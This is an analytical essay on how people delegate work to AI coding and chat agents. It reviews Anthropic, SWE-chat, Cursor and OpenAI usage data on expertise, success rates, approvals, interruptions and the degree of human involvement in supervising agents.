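The fall in repair work could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, or that it finds and corrects more of them while building, so nobody needs a separate session to fix them. Either would make it easier to hand over a whole job. New users probably contributed too, because management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among users outside software, and people in these occupations presumably bring more documents and data.

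Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose 27%, with increases of about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. All three rose by more than the average, so either other kinds of work rose less or the mix shifted towards cheaper tasks. The estimates are coarse, but the increases within each kind of work suggest that people were handing over larger or harder jobs.

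### Expertise and success

Claude also rated how expert each person appeared to be at the task, on five levels from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career, so a senior engineer who asks a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

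Experts seem to get more work from each prompt than novices do, but part of the raw difference arises because they bring different work. In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each extra level of expertise went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output.

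They also succeed more often. A session counts as a verified success if a model judges that the person achieved their goal and the transcript contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching change saved to the project or the person's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate level up |
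| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate level up |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate level up |
| Session failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% for all other levels |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate. A working knowledge of the subject appears to be enough to direct an agent fairly well, and mastery adds only a little. The low rates of verified success don't mean most sessions failed, because someone who asks how a program works may leave satisfied without running a test or saying thank you.

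The comparison adjusts for differences in the kind, value and subject of the work, but the ratings for expertise and success come from the same transcripts. Asking Claude to check its work can raise a person's expertise rating, and a passing test then counts as evidence of success. A person who always asks for tests would therefore score higher on both measures even if their code were no better. This overlap matters less for partial success, which needs no such evidence. Still, a session that went well may lead the model to rate the person's expertise too highly.

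In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations did only slightly better than everyone else. They reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others, and at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88%. Managers had the highest verified success rate. They may be good at directing an agent, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they asked for.

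### The same task in chat and in Claude Code

The choice of product affects how much people leave to Claude, even when they want the same type of output. In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic had a model rate Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork and scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output.

About two thirds of that gap, or 0.25 points, comes from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest comes from differences in what people make with each product. Anthropic's main example of the greater delegation is blog posts, which fall from a median of 13 rounds to a single prompt.

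Better models explain some of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model family, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a less powerful family, there was still a gap of 0.26 points. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems right if "the product" includes the people who choose it. Someone who writes a blog post in a coding agent is probably used to working with agents, and may already have a folder of notes and instructions for Claude to read. Comparing the same people in both products, like Perplexity's matched requests, would help separate the software's effect from its users' habits.

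Also, the autonomy score measures how many choices a task leaves to Claude, not how much of the work the person delegates. Games and websites therefore score near the top, while translations score near the bottom even when the person delegates the whole job. This helps explain why the average difference is only 0.37 points even though the number of rounds for blog posts drops so much.

### Who writes the code that developers keep

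Anthropic cannot see whether people use Claude's code after a session ends. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, followed the code further. They collected nearly 18,000 sessions from 589 developers on public software projects, about 69% of them from Claude Code. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits, the changes that a developer saves to a project's history. Entire compares snapshots of the code to work out who wrote each committed line:

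agent's share = agent-written lines in the commit / all lines in the commit

The researchers then divided the sessions into three modes.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of committed lines | 0% | Above 0%, below 99% | 99% or more |
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent-written lines that reached a commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
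| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| New security warnings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The trend is too strong to be chance, but the set of developers also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707 between the April and September data releases, and the newcomers may have had different habits from the start.

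*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses "vibe coding" narrowly, to mean giving an agent full authority over the code and its internal design. Baumann and colleagues define it only by who wrote the lines. A developer who dictates every function to an agent and rejects three versions before accepting the fourth is vibe coding by Baumann and colleagues' definition, but not by the narrower one.

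That kind of developer seems to be common. Baumann and colleagues found that roughly 46% of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, with little difference between the three modes. The figure is approximate because the model that labelled the prompts matched human judgments of pushback only 79% of the time and counted a change of mind as a correction. But people evidently keep directing the agent after they stop writing code. In 14.7% of the turns they interrupted, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, although such steps made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. This fits Anthropic's finding that people keep more control over planning than over execution.

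An earlier study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), found something similar among professionals through 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers planned the work, supervised the agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time, though they didn't always read the code. They also kept agents away from complex tasks and core business logic. Models have improved since then, so developers may now delegate some of that work.

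### Whether full delegation costs more

Baumann and colleagues conclude that vibe coding is costly and slow. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the cost per line divides the agent's bill by every committed line, including those the person wrote. If an agent writes all 100 committed lines for $2, the cost is $2 per 100 lines. If it writes 50 of them for $1 and the developer writes the rest, the cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent charged the same for each line it wrote. The times have a similar problem because they omit work the developer does before or after the session.

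Developers kept more of the agent's lines when vibe coding, which could mean that the agent did better work or, as Baumann and colleagues point out, that people looked less closely. The measured share of lines kept is probably too high in every mode, because Entire never captures a session if the developer discards all of its output.

The security result deserves more attention, but it also depends on the number of lines. A program called Semgrep scanned each project before and after a commit for patterns that often indicate a weakness. Vibe-coded commits added warnings at almost four times the rate of human-only commits. One rule, about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, produced a third of all the warnings.

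The rate for all commits was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate of 0.12. An average that low means that at most about 6% of the added lines came from vibe-coded commits, even allowing for rounding. Vibe coding accounted for 41% of sessions, so either it mostly produced small changes or some of the other commits were enormous. If those large commits included copied libraries or data files, the harmless lines would make human-only coding look safer than it is. Comparing commits of similar size and content would be a much better test.

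SWE-chat may also not represent programming in general. It covers early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

### Planning by experienced developers

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to LeadDev, in nearly two-thirds of first messages, users asked the agent to write code. In others, they asked it to explain errors, interpret existing code or draw up a plan, and more experienced programmers were more likely to make these requests.

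In SWE-chat, by contrast, only 12.1% of prompts asked for new code, while 18.2% asked for help understanding existing code. The two results are compatible because Sarkar looked at the messages that open a conversation, while SWE-chat covers every prompt, including the many questions and corrections that follow. Measuring only opening requests will tend to make coding look more delegated than measuring whole sessions.

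Cursor emphasises that companies merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became the default. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a team can review before adding it to a project. This is evidence that teams finished more changes, but it provides little information about who made the decisions in them.

Experienced developers were also more likely to accept the agent's code. Plushcap, in a summary of Cursor's post, puts the difference at 6% for each standard deviation of experience. Better planning could explain this, because an agent with clear instructions is more likely to produce what the person wanted. But acceptance also depends on how demanding the person is, as Cursor acknowledges, so the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced developers got better code. The result is still consistent with Anthropic's finding about expertise, and it comes from another company's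 product.

### Terminal sessions and cloud sessions

Where an agent runs affects which decisions a person can change in time. In a terminal, the agent's actions appear on the developer's screen as they happen. If the librarian from the earlier example sees Claude filter out the lost books, they can stop it and say that those books belong on the list. The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, which is short enough to watch, although one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. But a person who turns on auto-approve can walk away from a terminal too.

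With a cloud agent, the librarian would usually see only a working program and a shorter list than expected, and might not notice what was missing. The agent makes any planning decision that the first prompt leaves open, unless it asks the person. The person can reverse that decision afterwards, but first has to find it among all the others in the finished work.

Cursor reported in early 2026 that cloud agents created more than a third of the pull requests its own staff merged. It says developers give the agents initial direction, equip them with tools and review their work. Cursor sells these agents, and its staff probably use them more than most programmers do. The figure also counts every pull request equally, whether it corrects a spelling error or adds a new product.

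Cloud work makes the 70% and 20% averages harder to apply to delegation as a whole. Anthropic combined sessions from the terminal, Claude.ai and the desktop app, and people who send a job to the cloud may leave more of it to Claude than people who watch it run. Separate figures for the two groups would show whether people plan more carefully when they know they won't be watching, or just make fewer decisions.

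### The view from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff were early users of Claude Code, and their records go back further. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August of that year.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
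| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Staff were giving Claude fewer instructions for harder work. The 21.2 figure is not comparable with the ten actions per prompt in the later study of customers, because 21.2 is the length of the longest chain of actions in a session and ten is an average over all prompts.

The survey suggests more limited delegation. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, and others that it needed only a light check. In interviews, they said they handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to verify, and kept high-level design for themselves. That boundary was already shifting, since design and planning grew from 1.0% to 9.9% of Claude Code use between February and August.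 The answers were not anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, which makes the low figure for full delegation more striking.

A year later, the company published an estimate for its research and development as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic measures AI's share of the work by sorting it into levels of automation. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude had led about a quarter of the work in August 2026, with people giving it only broad instructions.

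The difference between "0–20%" and 26% doesn't show a rise in delegation, because the survey asked individuals what they could hand over completely, whereas Claude can lead work that a person later checks line by line. Still, people delegate more when Claude leads than they do in the average coding session, where they made 70% of the planning decisions. A person who gives only broad instructions may choose the goal and leave the approach to Claude, though the choice of goal can matter more than all the decisions that follow.

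Outsiders have had some access to Anthropic but cannot yet publish enough for readers to check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a related question, how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor key measures, including those it published in September.

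## Whether heavier users delegate more or collaborate more

The evidence is mixed on whether heavier users delegate more. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily, and during 2025 they gave it harder work with fewer instructions, which suggests that people delegate more as they use AI more. But among people who use Claude's chat product, longtime users are less likely than newcomers to hand over a whole task.

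Researchers disagree partly because they define heavy use differently. They have compared people by how long ago they signed up, countries by conversations per resident, and companies by tokens per employee. Someone who signed up two years ago and asks one question a month is an experienced user by sign-up date but a very light one by tokens used.

### Long-standing users in chat

Anthropic split Claude.ai users in a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026 into those who had signed up at least six months earlier and everyone else. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, reproduces the results on its page *Enterprise AI Analysis*.

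| Share of conversations | Newer users | Long-standing users |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Personal use | 44.3% | 40.3% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports the same 8.7-point gap in directive use. Task iteration accounts for less than half of it, so the remaining five points or so must come from feedback loops, learning, validation or conversations that fit no type. Feedback loops count as automation, so the two groups may differ less in automation than in directive use.

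In September 2025, Appel and colleagues suggested that directive use might be growing through learning by doing, as people became confident enough to hand over complete tasks. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that new data was evidence against this idea, but also gave learning by doing as a possible reason why experienced users collaborate more. If learning by doing can explain a shift toward either delegation or collaboration, the direction of the shift is not by itself evidence of learning.

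The timing of the sample may have widened the gap. Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl advertisements were bringing in many first-time users during the week of the sample, who may have asked for a single poem and left. It found similar results however it defined a long-standing user, but moving the cut-off from six months to a year would still leave first-day users in the newer group. Leaving out everyone's first month would be a better check.

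The split between work and other uses explains little of the gap. The share of conversations that were for work was 7.3 points higher among long-standing users. If work conversations were 20 points less directive than the rest, this would lower long-standing users' directive share by only about 1.5 points. Differences between specific tasks could matter more. The requests with the most experienced users included revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup, which often need follow-up. Follow-up is rarely needed for writing haikus, checking sports scores or suggesting party food, which were among the requests with the newest users.

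### Experienced users of Claude Code

The Decoder reports that experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without approving each action. Claude Code users who know more about a task also get more work from each instruction. These findings are consistent with the chat data because approving actions and revising results are different. A person can turn on auto-approve and then send ten prompts to revise what the agent built. That session would count as highly autonomous in a study of approvals and as task iteration in a study of conversations.

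The two studies also measure experience differently. Anthropic's analysis of approvals, published in February 2026, included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Someone who joined in October and ran hundreds of sessions would be among the most experienced users in that analysis but a newcomer in the chat comparison.

Anthropic suggests that some of the change in approvals may come from users adjusting Claude Code to suit their preferences, since its default settings at the time required people to approve each action. A programmer who always wanted the agent to run alone might take a few weeks to find the setting, in which case the change would not reflect learning.

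### Countries with more use per resident

Appel and colleagues compared countries with an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.57 times its share of that population. The data came from a million Claude.ai conversations in August 2025.

Countries use Claude for different tasks, so the researchers first predicted each country's automation share from its mix of tasks. Suppose that, worldwide, 60% of coding conversations and 20% of schoolwork conversations are automated. A country with 70% coding and 30% schoolwork would then have a predicted automation share of 48%. If its actual share were 55%, the remaining seven points would not be explained by its tasks. The researchers also removed the part of each country's usage score that its tasks could predict, then compared the two remainders.

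After adjusting for differences in tasks, countries with more use per resident had less automation. Each extra point on the index of use per resident was associated with about 3.1 percentage points less automation, and this relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation. A gap as wide as the one between India (0.27) and the United States (3.62) would correspond to a difference of about ten percentage points.

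In November 2025, Anthropic again found more augmentation in countries with higher use. People in those countries also gave Claude shorter tasks and left it fewer decisions. Across US states, use had no statistically significant link to task length or to Claude's autonomy. Differences in income, language or working culture, rather than heavier use, could therefore explain the pattern across countries.

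The index also can't distinguish a country with heavy users from one with many users. If 10% of one country's residents hold ten conversations each and 50% of another's hold two each, both countries average one conversation per resident and get the same score, even though the average user in the first is five times as active. A country can therefore score highly because many people use Claude a little, so comparing countries gives only weak evidence about what heavy users do.

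Appel and colleagues speculated that the first people to adopt AI in each country might use it in a more automated way, which would raise automation where adoption is low. The later chat data make that less likely, since the people who signed up earliest were less directive. But those data combine users from all countries, and early users in Nigeria may have little in common with early users in California.

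### Better-paid work

Anthropic matched work conversations in its June 2026 chat and Cowork data to the occupations that usually perform the task, then sorted the conversations into three groups by wage. Conversations in the highest-wage group had 1.53 times as many user turns as those in the lowest-wage group, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. The product of these ratios, about 2.05, is close to the 2.07-fold difference in total tokens.

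Anthropic concludes that users are not less involved when Claude produces more, and that the pattern looks more like AI assisting workers than displacing them. That is a fair description of a whole conversation, because users steer more in total. But if they send 1.53 times as many messages for 2.05 times as much output, they send about 25% fewer messages, and so steer less, for the same amount of output.

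Both calculations are correct. The total number of messages is a better guide to how much of a person's day AI work takes up, while the number of messages per page is a better guide to how much unexamined text could build up between human decisions.

People in better-paid occupations more often ask for outputs that need a lot of computing, which explains about 44% of the link between wages and token use. Types of output that leave more decisions to Claude also tend to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. An app, for example, requires many more choices and tokens than an explanation.

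Wages are assigned by task, so a student who asks for a marketing plan is counted under marketing managers, at $80 an hour. The comparison is good evidence that higher-value tasks involve longer exchanges, but it can't establish that better-paid people collaborate more.

### Companies that use the most tokens

OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier" firms and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical" firms. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June.

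Because OpenAI ranks the firms again every month, the June group may include many firms that were not in the January group. The figures therefore show that use became more unequal, but not that the same leading firms pulled further ahead.

Agents could account for most of a gap this large. Suppose that everyone at two firms generates one unit of output in chat, and anyone who uses an agent generates ten more. If 5% of staff at the first firm use the agent, the firm averages 1.5 units per person. If everyone at the second firm uses it, that firm averages 11, more than seven times as much, even though its users of each product are no more intensive than those at the first.

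Plugin and skill use also suggests that frontier firms delegate more. Each week, 21% of their active users use plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms, and 19% use skills, compared with 3%. People mostly use skills for repeated work. Still, token counts and plugin use are weak evidence of how often staff step in, because an employee who spends an afternoon going back and forth with an agent also generates a lot of output.

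Counting messages instead of tokens could change who appears to be the heavier user within a company, because collaborating takes more messages while delegating to agents uses more tokens. OpenAI reports that six months after adoption, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. But an executive who hands three long jobs to an agent would send fewer messages than a trainee who works through one report in 20 exchanges, and could still use more tokens.

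### Women and men

The survey that Anthropic linked to usage records comes closest to comparing individuals across products. After accounting for occupation, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, and the share of their sessions that used Claude Code was 6.3 points lower. Women also spent more active time in chat and worked with Claude more iteratively.

The difference between men and women in Claude Code use can explain only part of the difference in automation. Even if every Claude Code session were automated and no other session were, the 6.3-point gap in use would produce only a 6.3-point gap in automation, not the actual 7.3. If Claude Code sessions were 40 points more likely to be automated than other sessions, the gap in use would account for about 2.5 points. Most of the difference therefore seems to arise between men and women using the same product.

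The result may not hold for women who use AI in general, because women made up only 12% of the linked sample, or somewhat under 1,200 people. Adjusting for occupation also doesn't rule out differences in tasks, since people with the same job title can do different work. Within this sample, women were the heavier users by time in chat, and men were the heavier users by share of sessions in a coding agent. Women's use was more collaborative and men's more automated, as those products would suggest.

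### How chat can become more collaborative while delegation grows

A person can become less directive in chat and still delegate more overall. Suppose someone brings 200 tasks to a chatbot in their first few months, and 38% of the sessions are directive. Six months later, they again have 200 tasks but take half of them to an agent, where they delegate 80%. Their directive share in chat has fallen to 29%, but their share across both tools has risen to about 55%.

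| Invented example | Sessions | Delegated | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, all in chat | 200 | 76 | 38% |
| Later, in chat | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Later, with the agent | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Later, both together | 200 | 109 | 54.5% |

Across all of this person's work, the delegated share has risen by 16.5 percentage points. A study of chat alone would find that they had become more collaborative, and one of the agent alone would find that they delegate nearly everything.

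Their chat habits may not have changed. If the tasks are the same in both periods, 47 of the 76 tasks they used to delegate in chat have moved to the agent, along with 53 of the 124 collaborative ones. The tasks that always needed discussion stay in chat. The person's behaviour has changed only for 33 tasks, which they used to work through in conversation and now delegate.

In general, if *a* is the share of sessions that move to the agent, *c* the delegated share in chat and *d* the delegated share with the agent, then:

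overall delegated share = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ad*

With *c* at 29% and *d* at 80%, the overall share exceeds the original 38% once the person takes about 18% of their sessions to the agent. The result depends heavily on *d*. If the person took half their sessions to the agent but delegated only 40% of those, the overall share would be 34.5%, and they would have become more collaborative despite adopting an agent.

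The 80% is an assumption, and developers' frequent corrections in SWE-chat give some reason to doubt it. The example shows that the findings are compatible, but a real person's total could rise or fall.

The same effect may influence the comparison of countries, which covers only Claude.ai. If programmers in high-use countries had moved their most automated work to coding agents sooner than programmers elsewhere, their remaining chats would look more collaborative.

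### Learning, early adopters and people who leave

Long-standing users could be less directive in chat for several reasons. They may have learned that they get better results by working with the model. Early adopters may have been less directive from the start. Users who delegated may have left. Experienced users may also bring tasks that need more discussion. The studies adjust for only some of these possibilities.

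| Comparison | What the researchers adjusted for or held fixed | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive use by time since sign-up | Nothing in the published comparison | Tasks, early adopters, people who left |
| Success by time since sign-up | Task, type of request, model, use case, country | Early adopters, people who left |
| Approvals by experience | Only people who joined after 19 September 2025 | Preferences, tasks, people who left |
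| Automation by country | Task mix | Income, culture, number of users |
| Turns by wage | Only work conversations | Size of the job, who is asking |
| Automation by gender | Occupation | Tasks, who answered the survey |
| Tokens by firm | Nothing in the ranking, though the gap appears across industries and sizes | Share of staff who use agents |

Anthropic's best evidence that users learn with experience is that long-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Claude judged success from the transcript. The gap fell to about three points when Anthropic compared people within narrow groups of requests, such as valuing a company, and was about four after further adjustments for model, use case and country. Differences in the kind of task therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

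Anthropic applied these controls to success but not to directive use, so that result may not extend to delegation. With the controls, the directive gap might shrink by a similar amount or nearly disappear. Anthropic has the data to find out by running the same regression with directive use as the outcome.

Such controls cannot separate learning from early adoption. Everyone in the sample used Claude in the same week, so the users with more experience are always the ones who joined earlier. The programmers and researchers who joined first may have worked iteratively from their first day.

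Users leaving could produce the gap too. Suppose 100 equally active people join. Half are directive in 20% of their conversations and half in 56%, an average of 38%. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are still there six months later, the average falls to 29% without anyone having learned anything. But this requires 70% of the more directive group to leave and only 10% of the others, so departures alone probably don't explain the whole gap, though they could easily explain some of it.

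Some users also report that their own use changed. In Anthropic's interviews with its staff, many described starting with simple tasks and handing over more complex work as their trust grew. This matches the direction of learning by doing that Appel and colleagues first proposed. These staff mostly work with a coding agent and had reasons to persist with it, so their accounts fit the evidence from Claude Code better than the evidence from chat.

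Experienced chat users seem to collaborate more in chat, but the published data are poor evidence that experience is the reason. The evidence that heavier users collaborate more with AI in general is even weaker, because it leaves out the products to which people delegate most.

### Following the same people across products

A better study would follow individuals from the day they sign up, across every AI product they use. For each session it would record the task, the product, the number of human turns and who made the main decisions. It would also keep the records of people who stop using AI, so that a change in who remains would not be mistaken for learning.

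If people's directive share in chat fell only after they adopted an agent, and their total delegation rose, they would probably have moved work from chat to the agent. If the share fell just as much among people who never adopted an agent, it would be more plausible that people had learned to collaborate. If hardly anyone's habits changed, the gap between old and new users would have to come from who joins and who leaves.

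Anthropic already has some of the data needed to answer this question. Its linked survey covers three products, and Anthropic knows how long each respondent has used Claude.ai, because it adjusted for this when studying people's expectations about their jobs. It could now compare automation shares by experience across all three products. Repeating the comparison with the same respondents a year later would show who had changed. The data would still exclude their use of ChatGPT or other companies' agents, so a complete record would probably require volunteers to share their logs from several companies.

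Some research follows the same people over time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, tracked the company's employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, one analysis compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. Following the same people removes fixed differences between them, such as a lasting taste for new technology. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so just as a suitable project began. The analysis also measured output by the amount of code, which can rise whether people delegate or collaborate.

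A company could deal with the problem of timing by offering an agent to a random selection of chat users. It could then compare the number of tasks delegated across all products by everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it, with the number delegated by everyone who did not.

A change in Claude Code offers a rough test of whether users delegate more because they have learned to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began running in auto mode on 14 August 2026, with a classifier screening the agent's actions, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Since then, a session without manual approvals on those plans has been much weaker evidence of the user's experience or trust. If people on those plans also began giving the agent larger jobs and fewer corrections after that date, and Enterprise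 users did not, the new default would explain the change better than learning would.

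## Approvals, interruptions and questions while an agent works

People can supervise an agent by approving its actions one at a time, setting limits before it starts, interrupting it partway through, or answering its questions. Auto mode in Claude Code removes most approvals but keeps the other three methods, so a drop in approvals doesn't by itself mean that people have stopped supervising.

### Five roles for the person

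*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user keeps. Autonomy here means how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user, so a company can give a very capable model little autonomy by making it ask before every action. The paper's running example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

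| Role | What happens in the example | What the person can do during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page | Make or approve every decision |
| Collaborator | The agent reads the reports while the person analyses the data | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Answer questions, pause the agent and request changes |
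| Approver | The agent asks only for things like a password or agreement to the report's format | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them |
| Observer | The agent works until the report is finished | Read the activity log, or switch the agent off |

Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort companies' agents by risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely.

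A single coding session can involve several of these roles. A programmer might forbid the agent to touch one folder, answer its question about which database to use, and then stop it when a test hangs.

The word "approver" can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues use it for someone the agent rarely contacts. A person who confirms every command is nominally closer to an operator. But if that person clicks "yes" without reading, the agent has almost as much freedom as it would with an observer. Users may therefore play a different role from the one a product gives them, and detecting this requires usage records.

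### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

Anthropic published data on approvals and interruptions in Claude Code in February 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Even at the higher rate, most sessions have no interruptions. If a session has four turns, which is typical for Claude Code, and interruptions are spread evenly, the share of sessions with at least one interruption rises from 19% to 31%.

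Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of this is mechanical, since a user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt in manual mode but has to interrupt Claude under auto-approve.

The switch to auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole rise, however. Suppose people's interruption rate within each mode never changed. To get from 5% to 9% as auto-approve doubled from 20% to 40% of sessions, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approve and only 1% without it:

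0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large to come only from differences in which modes people used, so experienced users probably also interrupted more within at least one mode. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a separate interruption rate for each mode.

It is hard to tell whether more interruptions mean better supervision. Experienced users may interrupt more because they are watching actively and have a better sense of when to step in. They could also interrupt more while watching less and catching only some of the errors, if they give Claude harder work in which more goes wrong.

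| Invented example, per 100 turns | Turns that go wrong | Interruptions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Experienced user who supervises actively | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Experienced user who supervises less | 30 | 9 | 21 |

Interruption counts can't distinguish between the last two rows, because nobody records the errors that users miss. Anthropic concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", which is about as much as the data support. Its claim that the rise in interruptions indicates some active monitoring is also fair, since people can't interrupt a run they never look at, but how much they miss is unknown.

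Most interruptions also don't correct an error, although every interruption in the example does. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for the stop.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
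| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

If experienced users interrupt for reasons similar to everyone else's, they do so to add context or correct Claude in only about 3% of turns. Some of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could be due to impatience.

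The study's experienced users are also unusual. It covered only recent sign-ups, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Nearly all of this work was in software, where people can run tests to find mistakes. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approvals may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Questions from the agent

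Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and the difference grows as tasks become more complex.

Claude's questions matter for delegated work because they can wait until the person comes back, whereas an interruption requires someone to notice a problem as it happens. Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which returns a planning decision to the person. This fits the finding that people make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code.

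Anthropic treats the increase as a sign that Claude has some ability to judge its own uncertainty. It warns that Claude may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the count.

Complex tasks also contain more decisions. If the hardest tasks involve ten times as many choices as the simplest and Claude asks twice as often, the share of choices it asks about is one-fifth as large. Claude could therefore ask twice as often and still make many more choices alone. A better test would have someone review finished runs to see how often Claude continued when the person would have wanted it to ask.

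### Human involvement in other companies' agents

Anthropic knows less about agents that other companies build with its models, so it had Claude estimate how involved a person was in each of the nearly one million tool calls in its API sample.

| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Some human involvement, minimal-complexity tasks | 87% |
| Some human involvement, high-complexity tasks | 67% |
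| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person in the loop in some way | 73% |
| Irreversible action, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Claude used the instructions and conversation history that came with each tool call to judge whether a human was involved. It can mistake text from someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a customer's message that the agent is screening, for human involvement. In a sample that Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude can also miss human involvement, because a company's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

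The lower involvement on complex tasks has at least two plausible causes. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. Anthropic can't test the second explanation on its API because it doesn't know how experienced each user is.

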